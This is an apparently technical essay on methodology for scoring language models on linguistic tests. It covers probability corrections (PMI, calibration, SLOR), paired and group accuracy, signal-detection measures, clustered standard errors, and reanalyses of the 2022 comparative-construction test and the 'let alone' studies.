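In the Terry item, "quicker" means nearly the same as "faster", but probability that goes to "quicker" doesn't count toward the right answer. This might make "slower" look like the model's answer even when "faster" and "quicker" together are more probable.

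A tester can often rule out an effect from synonyms missing from the answer list. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) compares the total probability of all strings not on the list with the gap between the two best options. If "faster" has a probability of 0.55 and "slower" 0.25, all other strings total 0.20, which is less than the gap of 0.30. Even if all of that 0.20 belonged to synonyms of "slower", "faster" would still be more probable. Weissweiler and colleagues report only which candidate was more probable, so nobody can run this check on their published results.

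### Dividing by what the model expects anyway

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that applies to ordinary word frequency as well. They divide the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase of the same kind:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid \text{The bar closed because})}{P(y\mid \text{because})}.$$

The score compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after "because" alone, so it doesn't penalize an answer for being improbable after any "because". The logarithm of this ratio is a version of pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of how strongly two things go together. With this score, both "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" scored higher than "it was crowded".

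For the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 85.2% to 89.2% on COPA, the set of causes and effects that the bar example comes from. It was the best method or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the 16 test sets, depending on the size of the model.

The correction lowered accuracy in some cases. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the right answers there are often stock phrases that are probable in any context. If so, an answer's general probability was useful information, and dividing by it removed that information.

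Their evidence that the correction raises scores is stronger than their evidence that competition between surface forms was the main cause of the low uncorrected scores. They reversed every COPA question, as in the bar example, which removes the competition completely. If competition had been lowering the uncorrected scores, reversal should have raised them, but they rose in four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same in one and fell in three, including the largest. The correction probably worked for several reasons, including ordinary word frequency.

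More recent evidence on PMI correction is mixed. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring models during training, before any instruction tuning. It used 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion. One criterion was how far the best model scored above random guessing, relative to the noise in the scores. On this criterion, PMI correction did better than the alternatives (no correction, or dividing by the length of the answer) in 66% of direct comparisons among the small models, but in only 17% among the larger ones.

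PMI won only 18% of comparisons, even among the small models, on another criterion: whether scores rise steadily as a model trains. Qian and colleagues regard the differences between model sizes as suggestive, because they had only three larger models. The direction makes sense, though, because a model that makes little use of the question relies heavily on its general preferences, so removing them helps. In a model that uses the question well, those preferences do less damage, but the division still adds any error in the estimated divisor.

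### Calibration in the 2022 test

Weissweiler and colleagues used the same idea, which they adapted from the work on GPT-3 prompts by Zhao and colleagues. They called it calibration. They divided the probability of each candidate in the test sentence by its average probability in five sentences from which they had removed the information needed for the answer. With $a$ for a candidate, $S_b$ for the test sentence and $C_1$ to $C_5$ for the stripped sentences,

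$$P_c(a\mid S_b)=\frac{P(a\mid S_b)}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(a\mid C_i)}.$$

Take an S3 item, where "slower" is correct, and suppose a model gives "faster" a probability of 0.06 and "slower" 0.03. In the stripped sentences it gives them 0.05 and 0.01 on average. The calibrated scores are 0.06/0.05 = 1.2 and 0.03/0.01 = 3, so "slower" wins. (These numbers are invented too.)

The result depends on what the stripped sentences leave out, and the study tried three versions:

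- S5 drops both general statements and keeps the rest: "Terry is stronger than John. Therefore, Terry will be ____ than John."
- S6 keeps the general statements and the fact about Terry and John, but the conclusion is about two other people.
- S7 keeps the general statements and the names, but the fact uses an unrelated adjective, such as "Terry is louder than John."

None of the three contains enough information to choose between "faster" and "slower", so whatever preference the model shows there should be bias.

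Each version can remove only the biases that it reproduces. S5 contains no general statements, so no candidate comes last, and dividing by it does not correct for recency. Under S5, BERT-large changed its answer between the two orders of the statements 42% of the time, up from 30%. Its accuracy was 31.91% in S1, where the wrong word is nearest the gap, and 73.48% in S2, where the right word is nearest.

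S5 contains "stronger", so the divisor includes the effect of a learned link from "stronger" to "faster". As expected, the flips between S1 and S3 fell to between 22% and 56% in seven of the eight models, but they stayed at 79% in DeBERTa-XXL.

A model can flip less often without improving. Under S5, BERT-base's flips between S1 and S3 fell from 76% to 24%, but it was then wrong in both schemata on about 47% of items. Calibration had weakened its preference for particular words, and its preference for the nearest word became dominant.

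S7 replaces "stronger" in the fact, so the division does not remove a link between "stronger" and "faster". Such a link would explain why flips between S1 and S3 remained at 57% to 95% under S7. It can't explain the similar range under S6, 63% to 97%, because S6 keeps "stronger".

S6 has a different weakness. A model that doesn't keep track of who is who will treat the conclusion about two strangers like the one about Terry and John. If it has drawn the right inference, that inference also affects the divisor, so dividing cancels it along with the bias. The two calibrated scores will then be nearly equal, and tiny differences between words will decide the answer.

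The table gives each model's average accuracy over S1, S2 and S3, in percent, without calibration and with each version.

| Model | No calibration | S5 | S6 | S7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 46.8 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| BERT-large | 46.8 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 58.9 | 55.1 | 52.2 | 61.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 59.7 | 61.6 | 64.4 | 72.2 |
| DeBERTa-base | 49.9 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
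| DeBERTa-large | 51.0 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 49.0 |
| DeBERTa-XL | 48.3 | 46.8 | 43.9 | 43.7 |
| DeBERTa-XXL | 47.9 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 53.8 |

### Was RoBERTa-large above chance?

Weissweiler and colleagues conclude that calibrated accuracy is still close to 50% and that the models don't perform "clearly above chance". This is right for BERT and DeBERTa but hard to reconcile with RoBERTa-large's accuracy under S7, which was 69.53% on S1, 77.76% on S2 and 69.23% on S3. A preference for the nearest word can't explain these results, since it would lower accuracy on S1 and S3. A fixed preference for certain words can't raise accuracy on both S1 and S3.

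One reason for caution is that this is the highest of 24 scores, from eight models with three kinds of calibration each. The highest of that many scores will look good even if every model is guessing, and how good depends on how much the scores vary by chance.

The 144,800 sentences are not independent observations, because they reuse the same 20 adjectives and their antonyms. If each of the 380 ordered pairs of adjectives counts as one independent observation, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 2.6 points. The best of 24 guessing models would then score about 55% on average, far below the 72% that RoBERTa-large scored. If only the 20 adjectives count as independent, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 24 would score about 72%, the same as RoBERTa-large.

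The other results suggest that the first assumption is closer to the truth. The 18 combinations with BERT or DeBERTa all average between 43.7% and 54.7%, which is much less scatter than a standard error of 11 points would produce, though the comparison isn't perfect because a model that never changes its chosen word has little room to vary. RoBERTa-large also did better than that whole group with all three kinds of calibration and with none, so its result doesn't look like one lucky cell out of 24.

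RoBERTa-large probably made some use of the general statements, though not reliably. Even under S7, it kept the same word on 57% of items when the adjectives changed places. It was right in both S1 and S3 on about 41% of items, compared with the 25% expected from two independent guesses. It may also have found the statement with "stronger" and copied the other comparative, which works in all three schemata.

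The study could not settle the matter because there was no reason to prefer S7 before seeing the results. To confirm the finding, a researcher would choose the model and the kind of calibration in advance and test them on new adjectives. RoBERTa is an old model, so the test would reveal little about current systems, but it would show whether the main 2022 result, that no model used the construction's meaning, was true of all eight models.

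### Subtracting word frequency

Calibration needs a stripped sentence, and its results depend on which one the tester chooses. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, uses word counts instead. For a sentence $s$ with $N$ words $w_1$ to $w_N$,

$$\text{SLOR}(s)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\log P(s)-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(w_n)\right),$$

where $P(s)$ is the model's probability for the sentence and $p(w_n)$ is the frequency of each word in a large body of text. The sum is the log-probability that the sentence would have if somebody drew its words at random according to their frequency. Dividing by $N$ keeps long sentences from scoring worse just because they are long.

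*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) justifies the subtraction by arguing that a word should lower a sentence's rating if it is rare in that particular position, but not just because it is rare everywhere. For example, if two sentences are equally long and equally fluent, but one is about France and the other about Tuvalu, the one about France will usually have the higher probability because "France" is the more common word. SLOR removes that advantage. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), a study of how small models handle "let alone", uses SLOR instead of raw probability for the same reason.

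Hu and colleagues showed that SLOR equals the average PMI between each word and the words before it. SLOR is therefore the same kind of correction as the one by Holtzman and colleagues, except that it divides by the word's overall frequency, while theirs divides by the word's probability after a phrase such as "because".

The two completed versions of the Terry item differ in a single word, so the rest of the sum cancels when a tester compares them:

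$$\text{SLOR}(s_{\text{faster}})-\text{SLOR}(s_{\text{slower}})=\frac{1}{N}\left(\log\frac{P(s_{\text{faster}})}{P(s_{\text{slower}})}-\log\frac{p(\text{faster})}{p(\text{slower})}\right).$$

In this section's first invented example, "faster" was ten times as common as "slower" and the model favoured it by 2.5 to one. Subtracting the logarithm of ten from the logarithm of 2.5 leaves a preference of four to one for "slower", which is exactly the evidence the model had taken from the passage.

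The correction is exact here only because the example assumes that the model's bias equals the ratio of the word frequencies. If the bias towards "faster" were only three to one, SLOR would still correct for ten to one and wrongly favour "slower". Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, object that scores of this kind apply the same correction for frequency and length to every model, though models may differ in how much they need. They propose a replacement, MORCELA, which drops this assumption.

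SLOR also doesn't correct for influences beyond single words, such as the link between "stronger" and "faster", or the advantage of "brake" in a sentence about a car, which comes from the surrounding sentence and not from how common the word is. When two sentences contain the same words, as in Hénot-Mortier's pairs about tall and short people, the sums of word log probabilities that SLOR subtracts are identical, so it changes only the scale of the difference between their scores.

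SLOR also doesn't correct for how likely people are to express a message at all. It compensates when a rare name like Cordelia lowers a sentence's probability, but not when a sentence made up of common words describes an event that people seldom write about. In the pooled comparison by Hu and colleagues, SLOR and average log-probability did better than the three other scores, but still poorly.

Averaging the margins of S1 and S3 avoids some of these problems because it cancels a fixed preference for "faster" without using word counts. It also cancels a learned link between "stronger" and "faster", since "stronger" appears in the fact in both schemata. It does not cancel recency bias.

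## How matched sentences are scored

Averaging the margins of S1 and S3 cancels a fixed preference for "faster," but most studies report other scores. They count right answers (accuracy), changes between right and wrong (decision flips), or items answered correctly in both matched versions (paired accuracy). The same answers can look like complete failure on one score and partial success on another.

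### Four scores for the same answers

A general form of the invented margins used earlier makes the differences easy to see. Suppose several influences add up:

$$\text{margin} = u \pm v \pm r \pm n.$$

Here $u$ is what the model gains from the meaning of the passage, $v$ is the size of its preference for one word, $r$ is the size of its recency bias, and $n$ is the size of a learned link between a name and a word. A bias is added when it favours the correct word and subtracted otherwise. Names had little effect in the 2022 test, so the table sets $n = 0$, which leaves four cells. It uses $v = 2$ and $r = 0.5$.

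| Correct word | Its position | Margin if $u = 1$ | Margin if $u = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favoured one | Nearest the gap | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| The favoured one | Further away | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The other one | Nearest the gap | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| The other one | Further away | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The first model uses the meaning and the second ignores it. Both get two of the four cells right, so both have an accuracy of 50%. Only the average margin, which equals $u$, distinguishes them, at 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Accuracy at chance therefore doesn't show that a model is insensitive to meaning, because the effect of meaning may be too small to outweigh the bias.

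The next table adds two more invented models. "Flips" and "paired accuracy" compare cells that differ in which word is correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Flips | Paired accuracy | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u=1$, $v=2$, $r=0.5$ | 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| $u=0$, $v=2$, $r=0.5$ | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| $u=1$, $v=0.5$, $r=0.25$ | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| $u=0.1$, $v=0$, $r=0$ | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.1 |

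The last model's preferences barely depend on meaning, yet it gets a perfect score because it has no biases. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) use the usual pairwise criterion in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, but call it "extremely lenient" because even a tiny preference for the right sentence counts as success.

Someone who wants to rely on a model's answers needs to know its accuracy or paired accuracy, because sensitivity that doesn't make the answers correct is no use to them. Margins can show that sensitivity, so they are the scores to use when testing whether a model has learned anything about a construction.

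Margins have drawbacks too. A model that gives more extreme probabilities in general has larger margins, so average margins are hard to compare between models. A few items with huge margins can also dominate the average. And the influences may not simply add up. There is at least one case where they roughly do. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying models' inner workings, includes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." which should end with "Mary." Two internal signals help a model avoid "John," one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. With each signal coded as +1 or −1, the best linear fit to the margin was

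$$0.048 + 2.005 \times \text{position} + 0.768 \times \text{name}.$$

Those signals are useful cues rather than biases, and the fit covers a single task, so it supports the additive model only as an approximation.

Signal-detection theory offers a way to separate ability from bias when a tester has only right and wrong answers. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, it needs two rates. In the Terry test, the hit rate $H$ would be how often a model picks "faster" when "faster" is correct, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ how often it picks "faster" when "slower" is correct. With $z$ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

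$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr).$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two situations apart, and the criterion $c$ measures its lean towards one answer. Suppose one model has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 84%, and another has 70% and 30%. Their accuracies are 57% and 70%, but $d'$ is about 1.05 for both. The first model has lower accuracy because it leans heavily towards "faster" ($c$ is about −1.5), while the second has no lean ($c$ is 0). If a model always picks "faster," both rates are 100% and $z$ is infinite, so $d'$ and $c$ can't be calculated, and only the margins can show whether the model tells the situations apart.

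### Sensitivity behind a strong preference

Linguists have cancelled preferences in this way for years. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested an older type of language model on sentences such as "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise." The missing object is fine after "what" but not after "that." With "a gazelle" added as the object, it is the other way round. The researchers measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, in all four combinations and calculated

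$$(S_{\text{what, object}} - S_{\text{that, object}}) - (S_{\text{what, gap}} - S_{\text{that, gap}}).$$

A general surprise at missing objects raises both gap terms, so it cancels. Any general effect of "what" also cancels. A baseline that predicts each word from the previous four scored exactly zero. The two neural models scored clearly above zero, even with up to a dozen extra words between "what" and the gap.

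GPT-2 fails the direct test but passes the one that cancels its preference. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, re-ran a 2024 experiment by Lan, Chemla and Katzir with 8,064 sets of sentences such as "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon." This sentence is hard to read but grammatical, because "who" stands for the missing person after both "to" and "annoy." Adding an object ("annoy you soon") makes it ungrammatical.

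GPT-2 preferred the grammatical version, which has no object after "annoy," in only 5.61% of the sets. The second criterion was whether GPT-2 favored leaving out the object more in these sentences than in matched sentences that begin "I know that John's talking to Mary," where "annoy" needs an object. GPT-2 met this criterion in 68.75% of the sets. It apparently favors an object after a verb like "annoy" so strongly that "who" can weaken the preference but rarely reverse it.

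The 2024 study took GPT-2's poor results as support for the view that people need innate knowledge to learn such patterns. The 5.61% is weak support, since a model with some sensitivity and a strong bias would produce it. But 68.75% isn't impressive either, since a model would score about 50% if "who" had no systematic effect on it. GPT-2 had probably learned something about the pattern, though not much.

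### Paired accuracy in the 2022 test

Weissweiler and colleagues don't report paired accuracy, but it follows from the totals they published. Let $b$ be the share of items that a model gets right in both S1 and S3. Its S1 accuracy, $A_1$, is $b$ plus the share right only in S1, and its S3 accuracy, $A_3$, is $b$ plus the share right only in S3. The flip rate $F$ is the sum of those two other shares. Therefore

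$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_1 + A_3 - F).$$

For RoBERTa-large, this is (55.71 + 55.36 − 79.47)/2, or 15.8%. The table gives this figure for all eight models, as a percentage of items. The last column uses accuracies and flip rates after S7 calibration, which divides by probabilities from passages with an unrelated adjective in the fact.

| Model | Right in both S1 and S3 | Wrong in both | Right in both, after S7 calibration |
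|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| BERT-large | 0.0 | 26.7 | 1.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 23.8 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.8 | 4.7 | 40.7 |
| DeBERTa-base | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| DeBERTa-large | 3.3 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| DeBERTa-XL | 3.2 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| DeBERTa-XXL | 6.4 | 11.5 | 24.0 |

A model guessing at random on each sentence would get both right 25% of the time, and most of these models score far below that. A fixed preference for one word causes this, because a model that always picks the same word can't be right in both S1 and S3. A paired accuracy near zero is therefore evidence of a strong bias.

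In both S1 and S3, the correct word is in the first general statement, so a model that favours the earlier candidate gets both right. RoBERTa-base has this bias, as its drop in accuracy from S1 to S2 showed. The bias may help explain why RoBERTa-base appears to do much better on this pair, with 23.8% of items right in both schemata and almost none wrong in both.

S2 and S3 are a better pair because they differ in both respects. The correct word is "faster" and nearest the gap in S2, but "slower" and further away in S3. In the additive model, the margins are $u + v + r$ and $u - v - r$. If $u$ is zero, one margin is the negative of the other, so the language model gets exactly one of the sentences right and its two accuracies add up to 100%. They add up to between 96.3% and 103.7% for BERT and DeBERTa, 115.1% for RoBERTa-base and 123.4% for RoBERTa-large.

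The amount by which the two accuracies sum to more than 100% equals the share of items right in both minus the share wrong in both. RoBERTa-large must therefore have been right in both S2 and S3 on at least 23% of items, which fixed preferences for words and positions can't explain. After S7 calibration, its sum rises to 147%. The other models' sums also spread out, from 87.3% for DeBERTa-XL to 123.0% for RoBERTa-base, so a moderate excess after calibration is weak evidence.

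The calculation gives some support to the idea that RoBERTa-large used the general statements, though it can't rule out the copying shortcut mentioned earlier.

### Scoring twins as a group

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed paired accuracy as the standard score for Winograd schemas, in a more general form. For a group of closely matched items $x_{i1}, x_{i2}, \dots$ and any scoring function $f$, the group gets the score of its worst member:

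$$\text{groupScore}(x_i) = \min_j f(x_{ij}).$$

A model earns a point for a group of matched sentences only if it gets every version right. For twins scored right or wrong, this is paired accuracy. Larger groups are stricter, and the chance level falls from 25% for two versions to 0.4% for the eight versions of a Terry item.

One study trained RoBERTa-large on Winogrande and compared its score per sentence with its score per pair. It also tested the model on incomplete sentences, some without the two candidates ("doesn't fit into because it is too large") and some with only the part containing the pronoun ("because it is too large"). A reader can't tell from either fragment whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, so a model that scores above chance when offered the two candidates must be using something other than the meaning of the full sentence.

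| Test set | Input | Single sentences | Both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Winograd schemas | Full sentence | 89.71 | 79.41 |
| | Candidates removed | 60.72 | 40.35 |
| | Pronoun part only | 64.88 | 33.88 |
| Winogrande | Full sentence | 71.49 | 58.45 |
| | Candidates removed | 53.07 | 31.05 |
| | Pronoun part only | 53.11 | 22.34 |

On the standard schemas, models scored well above the chance levels of 50% and 25% even when the sentences were damaged, so part of their success on that set probably came from clues in the wording or from memory. RoBERTa, whose training text included many web pages, solved both damaged versions of the famous trophy sentence. On Winogrande, models scored close to chance on damaged sentences, although Elazar and colleagues suggest that this may also be because its sentences are less natural.

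The distribution of errors across pairs is more informative than the drop in score from single sentences to twins, because a score that requires two right answers can't be higher than one that requires a single answer. On the standard schemas, the model got 28 of 272 sentences wrong and 28 of 136 pairs wrong, so each failed pair contained exactly one mistake, which means the model chose the same candidate for both twins.

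On Winogrande, it chose the same candidate for both twins in 74 of 284 pairs. In another 44, it changed its choice but got both twins wrong. A fixed preference explains the first kind of error but not the second. In the second kind, the model reacted to the changed word but misunderstood its effect, or the pair itself was flawed. The group score counts both kinds simply as failures.

### Models without extra training

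Elazar and colleagues also tested models that had not been trained on Winogrande. They replaced the pronoun with the right candidate and removed the word that differs between the twins, so the model had to choose "large" or "small" in "the trophy is too ____" and in "the brown suitcase is too ____." RoBERTa-large did better when trained on this format than when trained on the original, so the format shouldn't have put the models without Winogrande training at a disadvantage.

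The first two columns of figures are theirs, for Winogrande sentences. The last two follow from them. All are percentages.

| Model | Single sentences | Both twins right | Both twins wrong | Same word for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 53.12 | 11.11 | 4.9 | 84.0 |
| BERT-large | 55.56 | 12.50 | 1.4 | 86.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 56.25 | 14.58 | 2.1 | 83.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.86 | 12.50 | 2.8 | 84.7 |
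| ALBERT-base | 52.78 | 7.64 | 2.1 | 90.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 58.68 | 20.83 | 3.5 | 75.7 |

The models chose the same word for both twins in 76% to 90% of pairs, which is the pattern of a strong vocabulary bias. A random guesser would do so in only 50% of pairs, and would get both twins right in 25% and both wrong in 25%. Elazar and colleagues instead conclude that the models perform randomly, and that they gained no common sense from their original training, because every paired score is below 25%.

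On the few pairs where the models changed their choice, they usually changed it correctly. The percentages fit a set of 144 pairs. If that is the number, ALBERT-xxlarge was right on both twins in 30 pairs and wrong on both in 5. The other models also had more pairs right than wrong, ranging from 16 right and 7 wrong for BERT-base to 18 right and 2 wrong for BERT-large. So "random" is too strong a conclusion. The models were slightly sensitive to the changed word, but their preference for one of the two answers hid most of that sensitivity. It may not be common sense, because a learned association between "suitcase" and "small" would have the same effect.

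### Two contexts and two targets

Ivanova and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing the same sentence in two contexts, as in the earlier example of the piano that is to Ali's right or left. The two designs use the same four probabilities in different ways. Suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities in the Terry test:

| | "faster" | "slower" |
|---|---|---|
| S1, where "faster" is correct | 0.06 | 0.01 |
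| S3, where "slower" is correct | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Comparing the words within each passage gives one right answer and one wrong, because "faster" is more probable than "slower" in both. Comparing the passages for each word gives two right answers, because "faster" is more probable in S1 and "slower" is more probable in S3. The two log-probability differences add up to about 0.87 either way, so the choice of comparison changes the accuracy but not the average margin.

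Comparing contexts makes it easier for a biased model to score well, but it introduces another bias. If one context makes both targets more probable, for instance because it shares their topic, the model will choose that context for both. Ivanova and colleagues therefore give one point for getting both targets right and half a point for getting one right. A model that picks the same context for both targets gets 50%, the same as random guessing on average.

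They also asked models to rate each combination of context and target from 1 to 5, and gave half a point for tied ratings. Many models gave every combination the same rating and so scored 50%. When ties earned no points, Llama-3-70B scored 58.8% and MPT-7B scored 2.1%. MPT-7B had scored 73.3% when it was tested on its probabilities instead. The scoring of ties can therefore make the same answers look like chance performance or like failure on almost every item.

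### How much the items are worth as evidence

Thousands of sentences made from one template are not thousands of independent observations. Suppose a model scores 60% on ten templates with 100 fillings each. If all 1,000 items were independent, the standard error would be 1.5 points. If the model always got either all or none of a template's fillings right, there would be only ten independent observations, and the standard error would be 15 points.

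Real sets fall somewhere in between. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data of this kind. With $d_i$ for the difference between the score of item $i$ and the average score, and $n$ for the number of items,

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j.$$

The first term is the square of the ordinary standard error. The sum, which covers every pair of items from the same group, is positive when items in a group tend to be right or wrong together and zero when they are unrelated. On DROP, a set of questions about 588 passages, accounting for clustering raised the standard error for one of Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34.

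Matched versions can instead make the sum negative. If a model always picks "faster," it gets one of S1 and S3 right and the other wrong for every item, so the sum almost cancels the first term. The model's average accuracy is 50%, with hardly any uncertainty. A tester who treats the versions as separate items will overestimate the error here and underestimate it for the templates.

Resampling whole templates handles both problems. The tester draws templates at random, with replacement, keeps all the fillings and matched versions of each, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the scores shows the uncertainty in the original score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions and their paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models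 are 40% to 60% too small.

In a typical case, *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026) uses 6,684 pairs of short stories to test how long events seem to last. The pairs come from 115 templates, so Bao and Srikumar warn that the effective sample is smaller than 6,684.

The 2022 items are harder to group because each one uses two adjective pairs and two names, so it belongs to several groups at once. A mixed-effects regression model can handle this by giving each adjective or name its own random deviation from the average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random effects to get results that also hold for items and wordings that might have been used instead. It treats the language models as fixed effects because testers choose them deliberately.

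Ivanova and colleagues used a regression of this kind to separate overlapping influences. In the raw data, models unexpectedly did worse on items with more frequent words. The two hardest topics, physical and spatial relations, also had the most frequent words. Once the regression controlled for topic, frequent words helped slightly.

They also filled their templates with five sets of names and objects. Across the five, the accuracy of phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, ranged from 69.6% to 77.1%, while human accuracy ranged from 94.2% to 95.7%. The gap between phi-2's best and worst sets is larger than the gaps between many of the models' average scores.

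Prompting adds another source of noise, which scores taken directly from probabilities don't have, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the results. If the questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

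No statistical method can make up for having very few groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five groups as essentially descriptive. All the items in the 2022 test share one basic wording. Resampling the adjectives can show how much the results depend on words such as "stronger" and "faster," but not how they would change if the passage were written differently.

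## How the choice of test sentences changes the result

Two studies led by Wesley Scivetti tested models specifically on "let alone", using different sentences, and reached different conclusions about smaller models. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) concluded that small models trained on little text learn the phrase's grammar but not its meaning. The 2026 follow-up concluded that some fairly small models do learn the meaning. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

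| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Example | I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate. | I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one. |
| Control word | and | or |
| What counts as right | both colour orders | each item separately |
| Chance level | 25% | 50% |
| Size of the models | 97 million parameters | 68 million to 13 billion |
| Training text (words and word pieces) | 100 million | 3 billion to 6 trillion |

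### Crates that differ only in colour

"I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate" implies that the green crate is heavier. According to the standard analysis, which Charles Fillmore, Paul Kay and Mary Catherine O'Connor published in 1988, "let alone" puts two things on a scale, with the second one higher. The scale can be weight, price, distance or anything else that fits the sentence.

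Colour has nothing to do with weight, so only the construction shows which crate is heavier. The 2025 researchers avoided sentences that depend on world knowledge because small models have little of it. A model might fail on "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid" only because it has not learned that squid is the less usual food. The researchers also used the same noun twice in each sentence, so that a preference for one noun couldn't affect the answer.

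Each item has four versions. The first sentence contains either "let alone" or "and," and the follow-up either fits the "let alone" construction ("The green crate is heavier than the orange crate") or contradicts it, with the colours swapped. After "and," neither follow-up has better support, so any preference there is one the model has regardless of the construction. An item passes if the preference for the fitting follow-up is at least as strong after "let alone" as after "and." The researchers measured these preferences with SLOR, the score that corrects for word frequency. They then repeated the test with the green crate first and counted an item as correct only if it passed in both colour orders, so chance is 25%.

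They trained two models on about 100 million words, an amount they call human-scale. "Let alone" occurs fewer than 400 times in that text. The models still did very well on three rules of form that apply to "let alone" but not to "and." They scored 88.1% on the rule that it can't join two complete clauses, 96.5% on the rule that it can't appear in sentences such as "It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift," and 98.6% on the rule that it normally needs a negative word such as "couldn't." The models scored 4.9% on the 16,887 items that test meaning.

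### What a score of 4.9% implies

Guessing would give about 25%, so these models had some regular preference that made them fail.

One possible explanation is a colour preference. A model that favours any follow-up beginning "The green crate" is right in one order and wrong in the other, so this kind of fixed bias always scores below 25%. The model might instead have a preference that makes it wrong in both orders, such as favouring follow-ups that mention the crates in the same order as the first sentence. It might also have learned the construction backwards. The published scores can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show how many items the model got right in exactly one order.

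The same study also trained new models on text from which every sentence containing "let" or "alone" had been removed. These models had no chance to learn a wrong meaning for "let alone," yet they scored 6.4% on meaning, about the same as before. So the low score probably comes from the items or the scoring rule rather than from anything the models had learned about the phrase.

The control may be part of the cause. In the published example, the score after "let alone" subtracts the follow-up in which the red sunglasses cost more from the one in which the black ones do. After "and," the subtraction is reversed, so a constant preference for one follow-up counts twice when it should cancel.

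Let $u$ be what "let alone" adds to the fitting follow-up and $p$ the model's constant preference for the follow-up in which black costs more. With the intended control, $p$ cancels and the model gets both orders right whenever $u$ is positive. With the printed control, one order requires $2p + u \ge 0$ and the other requires $-2p + u \ge 0$, so the model gets credit for the item only if $u \ge 2|p|$. A model with $u = 0.02$ and $p = 0.05$ would score 100% under the intended rule and 0% under the printed one. The error may be only in the printed example and not in the scoring code. The code is public, so this would be easy to check, and it matters a lot for interpreting the 4.9%.

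The researchers interpret the score as a lack of sensitivity because the differences between the two follow-ups clustered close to zero. Such small differences can still produce a very low score, since a slight preference that is always in the same direction causes as many failures as a strong one.

They also found a few templates on which the models scored above chance, and suggest that the models may have learned a little about "let alone" in particular contexts. This evidence is weak because they picked the ten best templates after seeing the results, and accuracy was low even on those. Six of the ten use a comparison word such as "cheaper" or "lighter," for which the right follow-up repeats the colours in their original order. A preference for repeating the order would help on those six, but it wouldn't explain the other four, which are all about what is further away.

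In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced the cause of another below-chance score. At several points in training, they tested the Pythia models on sentences like the earlier one in which John gives a drink to Mary, where the model has to choose the name that has occurred only once. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly 31.7% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while its general ability to predict text kept improving. Nine other training runs of the same model also fell below chance.

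The below-chance scores came from a set of attention heads that copied the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of these heads with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the preference for the wrong name weakened. A head that lowers the probability of the repeated name developed only later in training, and the fully trained models were almost always right. Nobody has done a similar analysis for "let alone," so the 4.9% shows that the models had a systematic preference, but it doesn't show that they were far from learning the meaning.

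### Why the 94% of GPT-4.1 is not a fair comparison

The researchers included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to show that the task is solvable, and it scored 94.0% on the same sentences. Colours give no clue to weight or price, so a model can't reach that score from world knowledge.

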